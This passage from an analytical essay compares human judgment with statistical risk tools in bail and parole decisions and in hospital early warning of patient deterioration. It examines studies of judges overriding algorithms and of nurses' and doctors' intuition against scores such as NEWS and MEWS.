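Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges with a statistical rule. When the rule replaced them in every case, it did better or worse than they did depending on how much harm one assigns to a missed court date compared with a needless detention. When it replaced them only where he had found systematic mistakes, mainly among the safest and the riskiest defendants, it did at least as well as the judges for every weighting he considered.

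This seems to conflict with the 24.7 percent gain because the two studies treat jailed defendants differently. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes with their best estimate. Rambachan allowed for the worst outcomes compatible with the lenient judges' records, so his method counts a gain only if it would hold even if the judges had good private information. In the middle of the risk range, where a modest amount of such information could change the right decision, the data can't show that the rule is better. At the extremes, changing the right decision would take much more information, and some judges made decisions there that no amount could justify.

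That is a better argument for limiting judges' discretion over the lowest-risk and highest-risk defendants than for removing it everywhere. Judges would still decide most cases, but defendants with clean records would be released. For the riskiest 1 percent, judges would have to defer to the model or at least overcome a strong presumption against release.

### From a simulation to a courtroom

Both simulations assume that the court follows the model's ranking. Rambachan and Ludwig call this a thought exercise, because in practice the judge makes the final decision. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant after reading the file might do the same after reading a score, and the judges who most need the model's help may be the least willing to accept it. The simulated gains are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a score could achieve than to a forecast of what would happen if judges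 received one.

Courts also use simpler tools than the model in the simulation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real use of advanced machine learning to assess crime risk, by Pennsylvania's parole board. They say the evidence is mixed on whether such methods beat older ones, perhaps because a criminal record contains only a few kinds of facts and so has fewer complicated patterns to find. If so, a simple tool might keep much of the gain, but this has to be checked for each tool.

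New York City introduced a new tool. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), who worked on the original study, disclose that the nonprofit Criminal Justice Agency paid the University of Chicago Crime Lab to build it. According to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, the tool adds up 25 points from eight factors, and its creators expected it to recommend release without conditions for 86.7 percent of Black defendants, 89.7 percent of Hispanic defendants and 90.7 percent of white defendants. Those rates are well above the share that judges released in the study's data, so the city also chose to tolerate more risk. The simulations that held the release rate fixed don't measure the effect of that choice.

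The law also changed in 2019, when New York's legislature ended cash bail for almost all misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, though it reversed parts of the change the following year. Many of the people whom judges jailed between 2008 and 2013 would now be released whatever the judge predicted, so a model would have fewer mistakes to correct. The remaining cases involve more serious charges, and a model trained on the old mix of defendants may rank them less well. The tool's developers rechecked its predictions against the new law and made slight adjustments, but they couldn't check in advance how judges would respond to the tool. Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* reports a study which found that judges were more likely to ignore its release recommendations when the defendant was Black.

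## When judges override a risk score

In the New York simulations a model made the decisions, but in courts that use a risk score, the judge makes the final decision. Those courts need to know whether judges do better than the score when they override it. Two field studies seem to conflict on this. In a large mid-Atlantic city, most judges who overrode the algorithm did worse than it would have done alone, while in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

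### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for age, criminal record, current charges and parole status, and gives the judge two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention in the 16 percent of cases with the top score for new arrests and release in the rest. Judges jailed 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

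The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a strict judge releases fewer risky people and comparing misconduct rates alone would be unfair. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or have a new arrest, a misconduct rate of 17.5 percent. The algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 12 of them would have missed court or had a new arrest, the algorithm's rate is 15 percent, and the judge's overrides have raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

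A judge might trust the algorithm's ranking but be more cautious than the people who set its cutoff. If she releases only the 70 percent of defendants with the lowest scores, she overrides many recommendations. But the defendants she releases have the same misconduct rate as those the algorithm would release if it also released 70 percent, so the method doesn't count her caution as a mistake.

Because the judge jailed some of the 80 lowest scorers, the algorithm's misconduct rate can't be observed directly, which is the selective labels problem. Like the New York researchers, Angelova and colleagues estimated the rate by relying on the fact that defendants were assigned to judges largely by chance. For example, suppose that among people who score below a certain cutoff, judges who release 90 percent see a misconduct rate of 13.0 percent, and judges who release 95 percent see a rate of 13.4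 percent. Extending the line to 100 percent gives 13.8 percent, the estimated rate if judges released everyone below that cutoff. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for a range of cutoffs.

One study found that overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had released people at random.

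All of these results depend on extending the lines. Without that step, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about everyone in jail. But the 90 percent figure is fairly secure. For most scores, some judges released nearly everyone who scored lower, so the lines don't have to extend far. In a more cautious version, which extends each line only as far as the most lenient judge, the share is at least 87 percent.

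The comparison with random choice is less certain because it depends on an estimate of the misconduct rate if judges jailed nobody. That estimate is 14.7 percent, below the 15.9 percent among people the judges actually released. Taken at face value, it implies that the people in jail would have had a rate of only about 9 percent if released, so the judges were jailing safer people than they released. But the estimate has a margin of error of about two points either way. At the top of that range, the people in jail would have had a rate of about 20 percent, as we would expect if judges could tell who was risky. The margin of error on the 70 percent figure is also wide, from about 42 to 97 percent.

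Judges might also have done badly on this measure because they were pursuing other aims, as some of Virginia's sentencing judges probably were. That is less likely here, because the law required bail judges in this city to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results barely changed when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, or weighted each by its estimated cost to society. When they split defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, in every group at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. These checks can't rule out that a judge knowingly took a risk because jail would have been unusually hard on one person.

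### What the better judges used

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for people with similar scores and records. They differed in their use of facts that the algorithm ignores.

Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a printed report that contained most of these facts, and the hearing lasted less than five minutes. The report included the defendant's race, address and phone number, a description of the charges, and sometimes a pretrial officer's note about matters such as evidence of mental illness or a threat to a witness. So this study provides little evidence about what a judge might learn by talking to a defendant.

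The researchers trained one model to copy the better judges' decisions and another to copy the worse judges', using only the facts the algorithm had. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges did better than their model and the worse judges did worse than theirs. In New York, a model trained to copy the judges did better than the judges as a whole. The results here show how such an average could hide a minority of judges with useful private information.

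Compared with the algorithm, the worse judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points and the better judges lowered it by 1.5. Since the overall average was an increase of 2.4 points, the better group must have handled about a fifth of the cases. This group is larger than the 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm because the researchers included any judge with more than a 10 percent chance of beating it. The gap between the groups may be exaggerated because the researchers sorted judges by the same outcomes they then compared.

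The worse judges gave weight to the wrong facts. They were much less likely than the better judges to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, though neither fact is closely related to risk. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or flagged by a pretrial officer as a danger, though both facts predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, by about 10 percentage points for people with the same score. The algorithm's report contained nothing about a defendant's finances, so a judge who set bail had to guess whether the person could pay. A wrong guess could keep a safe person in jail or let a risky one out.

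Unrelated cases also affected the worse judges. After they heard the case of someone accused of a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rates fell by an average of 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates didn't change detectably after such cases. These cases are alarming but provide almost no information about the next defendant. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the worse judges' rate at its lowest, about 12 points down, in the second shift after the case. Across all judges, release rates fell 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people released did not detectably fall.

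The researchers surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to set money bail. The better judges reported putting more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race and other demographic factors. With so few judges, these differences are only just distinguishable from chance, but they fit the court records, which show that the better judges were about 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or testing and about 13 points more likely to require supervision.

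The judges who do better than the algorithm may not be better at predicting. The researchers' method assumes that the conditions of release don't affect whether a defendant commits misconduct. But if a judge notices an addiction and sends the defendant to treatment, the treatment may prevent a new arrest. The judge would then do better than the algorithm without ranking defendants' risk more accurately. The algorithm couldn't make this contribution, since it recommends check-ins by phone or in person but not treatment. But it isn't evidence that the judge's forecast should change the score.

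### Showing the score or withholding it

In the Dane County trial, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) printout in about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random. In the 2025 version of their paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the printout did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. A decision counted as wrong if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who wouldn't have committed a new crime, or gave a signature bond to someone who did.

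The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation more often when the printout was provided. But according to the counts in the 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge imposed cash bail about equally often, in 25.6 percent of cases with the printout and 25.2 percent without it. The printout therefore changed who got cash bail more than how many people did, and the new choices were apparently no better than the old ones. This fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

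The trial gives only a range for how the PSA alone would have done, but the researchers found that it would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge. In the 943 cases without the printout, the PSA recommended cash bail for 344 people (36 percent) and the judge imposed it on 238 (25 percent). Following the PSA would have added cash bail for 195 people and removed it for 89. Even if none of those 89 would have committed a new crime, the PSA would still have imposed more needless bail than the judge unless at least 106 of the 195 (54 percent) would have committed one. Only about 25 percent of all the arrestees in the trial had a new crime on record.

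The PSA produced more false positives largely because it was harsher, and a much better predictor with the same cutoff might have done so too. The trial did not clearly show that the PSA made up for this by missing fewer people who went on to commit crimes. How the PSA compares with the judge overall depends on how much each kind of error matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly preferable if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Below that ratio, the data couldn't settle the question.

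Under the threshold formula used for detention, a court that accepted the 1.78 ratio would impose cash bail only on people whose risk was above 64 percent. Most judges would probably choose a much lower threshold, and for them the trial leaves the question open for new crimes. The evidence against the PSA is stronger for missed court dates and violent crime, where the 2024 version found that following the PSA would have led to significantly more total mistakes, even with both kinds of error counted equally.

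The results also call for caution because they cover only about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method, not as final findings. A judge who sees the printout in half the cases may also learn to guess its contents in the others, which would make the two groups more alike and could hide a benefit.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the judge should follow the PSA's recommendation. The best rule they found was to follow it only for people with the violence flag and fairly high scores for the other two risks. But even this rule was guaranteed to prevent only about four mistakes per 1,000 cases. They also tried replacing the PSA with Llama 3, a 2024 language model, giving it the same facts about each arrestee. Its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions and would have led to more needless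 cash bail.

### How both results can be true

The studies addressed different questions. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, while the Wisconsin trial evaluated the PSA's recommendations, which depended on the cutoff the county had chosen. An invented example shows how much this matters. Of 100 defendants, 25 would commit a new crime if released. A formula puts 20 people in its highest-risk group, 20 in its middle group and 60 in its lowest, and 10, 6 and 9 of them, respectively, would offend. A judge detains 20 people, of whom 8 would have offended.

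| Who decides | Detained | Needless detentions | Released people who offend | Total mistakes | Offending rate among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 17 | 29 | 21% |
| Formula, detaining as many people as the judge | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 19% |
| Formula, detaining the top two groups | 40 | 24 | 9 | 33 | 15% |

The mid-Atlantic study's method compares the first two rows, and the formula does better. The Wisconsin trial's method compares the first and last rows, and the formula makes more mistakes than the judge. The formula ranks people identically in both comparisons. If releasing someone who offends counted as twice as bad as a needless detention, the formula would also do better in the second comparison, with 42 points to the judge's 46 (lower is better).

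In the mid-Atlantic city, the cutoff hardly mattered, because the algorithm recommended detaining 16 percent of defendants and the judges jailed 17 percent. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36 percent, but the judge imposed it on 25 percent. Testing the PSA with a cutoff lenient enough to match the judge's rate would show whether it ranks people worse than the judge or was only too harsh. This wouldn't require a new experiment, because the trial's method can evaluate any rule that uses the recorded facts.

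The tools also differ. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from local records and updated it several times, and its scores did almost as well as a more elaborate machine-learning model. The PSA uses age and eight or nine facts about criminal history. If the formula in the table were weaker, and only 7 of the 20 people in its highest group would have offended, the judge would make fewer mistakes than the formula (29 rather than 31) even when both detained 20 people. The PSA could be weaker in this way, but the trial doesn't show that it is.

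The studies also differ in the number of judges. Angelova and colleagues had 62, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues describe one judge deciding with and without the PSA. Suppose that nine judges out of ten raise misconduct by 2.8 points compared with an algorithm, and the tenth lowers it by 1.2. The average is an increase of 2.4 points, the same as in the mid-Atlantic city. A trial of only the tenth judge would correctly find that this judge beats the algorithm, but the finding would not hold for the other nine. The Dane County judge may also have had more information, having heard from the defence lawyer, whereas mid-Atlantic judges had usually decided before the hearing began.

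The mid-Atlantic judges always had the algorithm's scores, so we can't tell from that study whether they would have done better or worse without them. The algorithm alone did better than most of these judges. This is compatible with the Wisconsin finding that seeing the PSA didn't help the judge. Neither study provides much support for the most common arrangement, in which a judge sees the score and then decides.

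We also can't tell from either study how well a mechanical combination would work. As in New York, the judges recorded only their decisions, not estimates of risk that a court could average with the algorithm's.

### When an override changes the outcome

Parole officers can also override a risk score. *Striking a Balance*, a working paper by Assamidanov and Powell (2023), studies people whom Georgia released on parole between 2013 and 2015. Powell worked for the state agency that supervises parolees. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended standard, high or specialised supervision, but officers could choose a different level. The main comparison covers 8,352 people whose scores were near the cutoff between two levels.

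| Officer's decision | People | New arrest within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose lighter supervision | 941 | 63% |

These raw figures don't show what the overrides achieved, because officers chose whom to treat differently. The people they supervised more strictly were slightly older and had fewer drug and property arrests, so they might have had fewer new arrests anyway. To account for this, Assamidanov and Powell treat the assignment of people to officers as random, though they acknowledge that it often isn't in parole. They conclude that stricter overrides reduced new arrests and that lighter ones had no significant effect.

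That could mean officers noticed risks the algorithm had missed. But if strict supervision prevents crime, it might have worked just as well on people chosen at random. To show that officers' judgment adds something, the study would need to compare the people they picked with others who got the same extra supervision for a different reason, such as a slightly higher score. The finding on lighter supervision is also weaker than it sounds, because with 941 people in that group, even a simple comparison could miss a difference of about three percentage points.

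The records suggest that officers may have cared about violence, which the score left out. People whose officers supervised them more strictly than the algorithm recommended had an average of 0.49 convictions for violent crimes, compared with 0.29 for those whose officers followed it. The study counts any new felony or misdemeanour arrest as a failure. An officer who worries more about an assault than a shoplifting charge could reasonably supervise someone with a violent past more closely, even if that person is less likely to be arrested again for any offence.

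### Can a court find the skilled judges in advance?

If about one judge in ten does better than the algorithm, a court would want to let those judges override it and hold the others closer to its recommendations, but it can only do this if it can identify the better judges beforehand. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' backgrounds were almost no help in identifying them. Years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and time as a prosecutor didn't predict who was in the better group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but with so many characteristics in the analysis, one could easily look important by chance.

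How often judges overrode the score didn't distinguish the best judges from the worst either, although managers who made frequent exceptions in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's hiring study tended to make worse hires. A court that discouraged frequent overrides would therefore restrict its best judges as much as its worst.

A judge's past results are more useful. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and estimated the judge's performance in each. After allowing for chance, they found a correlation of 0.64 between the two halves. Judges they estimated to be 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half were on average about 0.7 points worse in the second. Because only 54 judges had enough cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 points, but the differences between judges are very unlikely to be all luck.

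Even so, a court needs a long time to learn much about one judge. Over three and a half years, the 62 judges handled an average of about 610 cases each and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16 percent, chance alone would typically move a judge's rate by about 1.6 percentage points, which is as large as the better group's advantage over the algorithm. To halve the effect of chance, the court would need four times as many cases, or about 14 years at that pace. Judges who work full-time in the bail court would reach that number sooner, but many judges covered only nights and weekends.

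A court could benefit from these records without being certain about each judge. It could start by assuming that a new judge is like the average one, who did worse than the algorithm, and allow more discretion as evidence builds up that the judge's overrides work. But some judges would then have more power than others over people facing the same charge. A defendant might reasonably object to going to jail because of an override that the court wouldn't have allowed another judge to make.

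Angelova and colleagues suggest two alternatives that don't require ranking judges. The first is to teach other judges what the better ones do, such as checking what a defendant can afford before setting bail, and to tell judges more about the people they released who later got into trouble. The second is to add the facts the better judges use to the algorithm. This would work for any fact that predicts misconduct, such as the pretrial officer's warnings. It would work less well for a substance abuse problem if the better judges' advantage came from getting people into treatment. An algorithm that treated addiction only as a reason for a higher score could lead to jail for the people those judges were helping to avoid it.

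## Do nurses and doctors see what warning scores miss?

Bail judges record only their decisions, so researchers must infer what a judge might have known. Hospitals can collect better evidence, because a nurse can write down how worrying a patient seems while a formula scores the same patient. Several research teams have asked nurses or doctors for such judgments.

### What the score adds up, and what it leaves out

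Hospitals use early warning scores to spot patients who are getting worse. The Modified Early Warning Score, or MEWS, gives points for blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness, with more points the further each is from normal. A heart rate between 111 and 129, for example, earns 2 points. The points are added together, and *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) classes a total of 3 or 4 as intermediate risk and anything higher as high risk. Britain's National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, works the same way but also counts blood oxygen and whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen. At a set total, staff check the patient more often, call the ward doctor or summon a rapid response team with experience in critical care.

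Some emergencies barely affect the vital signs that warning scores use. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, a commentary on one of the nursing scales, gives the example of a patient who is having a heart attack but scores below 5 on NEWS. The scores also use the same fixed ranges for every patient, whereas a nurse who looked after a patient yesterday can see that he is paler or slower today.

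Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies and listed 37 signs that make nurses worry. Their work led to the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score, a checklist of nine indicators. The examples in this table come from the review.

| Indicator | What nurses notice |
|---|---|
| Breathing | can't speak in full sentences, noisy breathing |
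| Circulation | cold feet, clammy skin, a bit paler than before |
| Temperature | fever, violent shivering |
| Mental state | sleepy, slower, says less than usual |
| Agitation | can't get comfortable, presses the buzzer more often |
| Pain | new or increasing pain |
| Unexpected course | not eating, not responding to treatment |
| Patient feels unwell | a sense of impending doom |
| Nurse's own observation | a look in the eyes, a change in behaviour |

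The first four overlap with what an early warning score measures, though nurses may notice a change before it is large enough to raise the score. MEWS and NEWS don't include the other five. The review also found a tenth group of signs, a gut feeling the nurse couldn't explain. It isn't on the checklist, but nurses who use the checklist also record whether they are worried.

### Asking nurses for a number

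In *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues asked nurses on two medical and two surgical wards at the Mayo Clinic to rate each patient from 0 to 4 on a scale called the Worry Factor. The nurses did this at the start of every shift and again whenever their view changed. A rating of 2 or more meant that the nurse thought the patient was already getting worse. The nurses gave a starting rating of 2 or more in only about 2 percent of 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift).

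The ratings ranked patients very well by their risk of transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, with an AUC of 0.92 when the researchers grouped the ratings into three levels and 0.96 when they used all five. Transfers occurred on only 0.15 percent of patient-days, but the rate was 2.6 percent for patients rated 3 or 4 and 5.8 percent for those rated 4.

Three reviewers who didn't know the ratings also read the records of 492 episodes in which a nurse had flagged a likely deterioration. In 380 of them (77 percent), at least two agreed that the patient had been getting significantly worse and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. The reviewers confirmed 79 percent of the alarms raised by nurses with more than a year's experience and 68 percent of those raised by newer nurses, so some of this skill probably comes with practice.

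However, nobody calculated an early warning score for the same patients. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compared their AUC with published figures for scores tested on patients elsewhere. The reviewers also read only the cases that nurses had flagged, so the 77 percent figure doesn't measure how many deteriorations the nurses missed.

Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues (2024), in *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale*, compared nurses' intuition with NEWS in a hospital near Brussels. Nurses filled in a nine-item scale covering signs such as restlessness, a staring gaze or a change in skin colour, and a bedside monitor calculated NEWS. Within 24 hours, ten of the 313 patients died, needed a resuscitation call or went unexpectedly to intensive care.

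| Rule | Patients flagged | Serious events caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse scale of 5 or more | 31 | 9 of 10 | 22 |
| NEWS of 5 or more | 11 | 3 of 10 | 8 |
| Either one | 38 | 10 of 10 | 28 |

The last row follows from the published results. NEWS flagged seven patients the nurses hadn't. Haegdorens and colleagues found that adding NEWS was worthwhile only for a hospital willing to check more than seven patients to find one emergency, so one of those seven was the patient the nurses missed.

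Ten events are too few to prove much, since catching nine of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100. The nurse scale also flagged nearly three times as many patients as NEWS, which makes it easier to catch more events. The AUC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the cutoff, and the nurse scale's was 0.14 higher. When the researchers put both scores in one equation, NEWS added almost nothing. But nurses filled in the scale when they had time or when something worried them. They also had NEWS available at the bedside, so their answers may already have included the information in NEWS.

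Cases with normal vital signs offer a cleaner test, because the score then gives no cause for alarm. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2018) followed three surgical wards for a year. Vital signs were normal in 18,727 sets of measurements, and nurses were worried in 605 of them, about 3 percent. They called the doctor 62 times, and more than half of the calls led to a necessary intervention. Acting on worry in these cases therefore led to at most about 30 unneeded calls across the three wards that year. The outcomes of the calls give little evidence about the other 543 cases, in which a nurse was worried but didn't call.

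*Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) found similar evidence in an analysis of 3,522 surgical patients. Among patients whose vital signs had changed only slightly, nurses had expressed worry more often about those who later died unexpectedly or needed an unplanned move to a higher level of care. Adding the nine indicators of worry to an early warning score improved its predictions.

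### When worry causes the transfer

Of the 102 events in that analysis, 97 were transfers and only five were deaths. Counting transfers is a problem in most research on nurses' worry, because staff decide whom to transfer. If a worried nurse calls a doctor who takes the worry seriously and sends the patient to intensive care, the nurse's worry has helped cause the transfer it is credited with predicting.

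A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose nurses worry about 20 of 1,000 patients at random. Doctors move five of the 20 to intensive care as a precaution, and five of the other 980 because they are seriously ill. Half of the transferred patients had a worried nurse, compared with 1.5 percent of those who stayed on the ward. The nurses' worry predicts transfer with an AUC of 0.74, even though it contains no information about who is ill.

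At the Mayo Clinic, nurses' worry could easily have led to the rapid response calls that seemed to confirm it. When nurses raised a patient's worry rating to 2 during a shift, they called a doctor or another senior clinician in 93 percent of cases, and when they raised it to 4, they did so in 98 percent. After a rating of 4, 63 percent of patients had a rapid response call within 24 hours. Many hospitals accept a nurse's worry as enough reason for such a call, so the call is a poor check on whether the worry was justified.

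Counting transfers can also make nurses look less accurate than they are. If a nurse calls early and the doctor's treatment works, the patient stays on the ward and the worry looks like a false alarm. Reviewers at the Mayo Clinic confirmed 380 deteriorations but there were only 76 transfers to intensive care, so many worried nurses were probably right about patients who never needed a transfer. An AUC based on transfers could therefore be too high or too low.

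Death is a better test, because a nurse's worry is unlikely to cause it. Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, studied 361,927 visits to an emergency department in Rome. Triage nurses had sorted patients into what the researchers treated as three levels of urgency. The researchers also calculated five early warning scores from the vital signs taken on arrival. In predicting death or intensive care within 24 hours, the nurses' ratings had an AUC of 0.872 and the best score, ViEWS, had 0.875, effectively a tie.

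Despite the tie, the nurses predicted intensive care better than all five scores and death worse than four of the five. We would expect this pattern if triage decisions influence who gets an intensive-care bed.

Bonadia and colleagues suggest another explanation, which may also be true. Triage nurses look for patients whom urgent treatment can help, and those aren't always the patients most likely to die. The median age of those who died was 81, compared with 68 for those who went to intensive care. A nurse might recognise that a very frail man is dying and still not give him the most urgent code. Counting his death as a failed prediction would penalise the nurse for pursuing a legitimate aim, as with the Virginia judges who were lenient to young defendants. The researchers had incomplete data on patients' prognoses and on instructions to limit treatment, so they couldn't separate the two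 explanations.

The nurses' one practical advantage was that they raised fewer false alarms. Their most urgent category caught about 60 percent of the patients who died or went to intensive care, with roughly 12,500 false alarms over ten years. ViEWS with a cutoff of 6 caught the same share with about 21,500. But some of the nurses' alarms counted as correct because the patient was transferred to intensive care, and the nurses' own coding may have influenced those transfers.

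### Doctors' first impressions of sepsis

Doctors have done even better against simple scores. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis*, Knack, Scott and colleagues (2024) asked emergency doctors to estimate from 0 to 100 how likely a critically ill patient was to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. "Gestalt" here means a doctor's overall impression. The study covered 2,484 encounters with 59 senior doctors, who gave their first estimate 15 minutes after the patient arrived. About 11 percent of the patients left hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis.

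| Predictor at 15 minutes | AUC |
|---|---|
| Doctor's estimate | 0.90 |
| Statistical model fitted to the hospital's own patients | 0.84 |
| Three standard sepsis and organ-failure scores (SIRS, SOFA, qSOFA) | 0.67 each |
| MEWS | 0.66 |

The doctors outperformed the standard scores mostly because those scores were weak. A model fitted to local patients closed about three quarters of the gap. The scores were also often missing data. Morgenstern (2024) notes in *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*, a critique of the study, that at 15 minutes the charts contained enough data to calculate MEWS for only 59 percent of patients and the full SOFA score for 2 percent. Waiting until 60 minutes made little difference to the results.

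The lead of 0.06 over the fitted model is harder to dismiss, but the study used the discharge diagnosis as the correct answer, and that diagnosis may reflect the first doctor's opinion. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics and records the suspicion, and the colleagues who later choose the diagnosis read that record. No laboratory test can independently confirm sepsis. As Morgenstern points out, a high SIRS or SOFA score counts as sepsis only if a doctor also judges that the patient has an infection.

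Morgenstern, an emergency doctor who admits to a bias against decision tools, thinks the study probably understates how good the doctors were. Some patients may have developed sepsis days after arriving, in which case a low estimate at 15 minutes was correct at the time. He also notes that every patient the doctors rated unlikely to have sepsis but who left with that diagnosis had received antibiotics in the emergency department. The researchers counted an estimate above 50 as a prediction of sepsis, but the doctors were evidently willing to treat at a much lower probability.

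The evidence is less favorable to doctors for other diagnoses. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, collected 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons between a rule and clinical judgment. They looked at how many patients each method cleared and how many of those patients had the disease.

In 36 of the comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed similar shares of disease, and in nine of those the rule had the advantage of clearing more patients. In eight comparisons the rule missed more disease. In the remaining two it missed less but gave more false positives.

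This rough parity is a worse result for formulas than Grove and Meehl's, but it doesn't suggest that doctors usually beat a good rule by as much as they beat the sepsis scores. It also doesn't show whether doctors and rules miss the same patients, which determines whether combining them would help.

### Reading worry from the chart

Asking nurses for a rating helps only if they give it and someone listens. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) cites a hospital where nurses' worry, rather than any measured trigger, led to nearly 25 percent of rapid response calls. But it also cites a study in which many nurses didn't call the team even though they were concerned and knew that the patient met the criteria.

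A system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) infers nurses' concern from their charting instead of asking them about it. When nurses are worried about a patient, they check the patient more often and write more in the record. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, describe a model trained on 217,166 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would deteriorate in the next 24 hours. It uses patterns in nurses' charting, including entries made at unusual times. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, visible to all the nurses and doctors on the team. Rossetti and colleagues say it can give warning up to 42 hours earlier than other systems.

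A trial tested the icon in 74 hospital units across two American health systems. Of these, 37 were randomly assigned to get the icon, and the other 37 carried on as usual. The trial ran for a year in each system and covered 60,893 hospital stays.

| | Units with CONCERN | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |

After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the risk of death was 35.6 percent lower with CONCERN (95 percent confidence interval 22 to 47 percent). Patients also had shorter stays and slightly less sepsis, but their risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9 percent higher. Extra transfers made the studies of worry harder to interpret, but here a plausible explanation is that the icon prompts doctors to look at patients sooner, so more of them reach intensive care in time to survive.

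The true effect on deaths is probably smaller. The raw percentages exaggerate it because 12 of the usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with nine of the CONCERN units, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. The adjusted figure accounts for this difference.

A bigger concern is how the trial counted deaths. As Rossetti and colleagues describe it, the analysis of each patient stopped at the first serious event, so the 181 and 265 deaths include only patients for whom death was that first event. Someone who went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later would count as a transfer, not a death. Since CONCERN increased transfers, it may have removed some deaths from the count without preventing them. The adjusted result amounts to about 100 fewer deaths than expected, so this would have to happen often to explain the whole difference. Comparing all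 deaths in the two groups would settle the question.

The trial also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any serious event. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders earlier with dying patients, the trial would have excluded more of those patients from the CONCERN group.

Even if the reduction is real, the trial can't show that nurses' judgment caused it, because the comparison was with usual care, not with an icon driven by vital signs. A coloured warning in front of the whole team might have helped regardless of what information it used.

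### Does charting add to vital signs?

Wan and colleagues tested the information separately from the display. They used records of 63,285 intensive care patients in 208 American hospitals, 3,420 of whom died or had a cardiac arrest. They made predictions from MEWS alone, from how often nurses charted each kind of observation, and from both together. They used only data from at least 12 hours before the event or, for patients who recovered, at least 12 hours before discharge. Nurses had recorded heart rate an average of 37.5 times for patients who deteriorated and 24.7 times for the others.

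| Information used | AUC | Deteriorating patients flagged | Flagged patients who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS | 0.67 | 24% | 12% |
| Charting frequency | 0.67 | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 0.71 | 28% | 26% |

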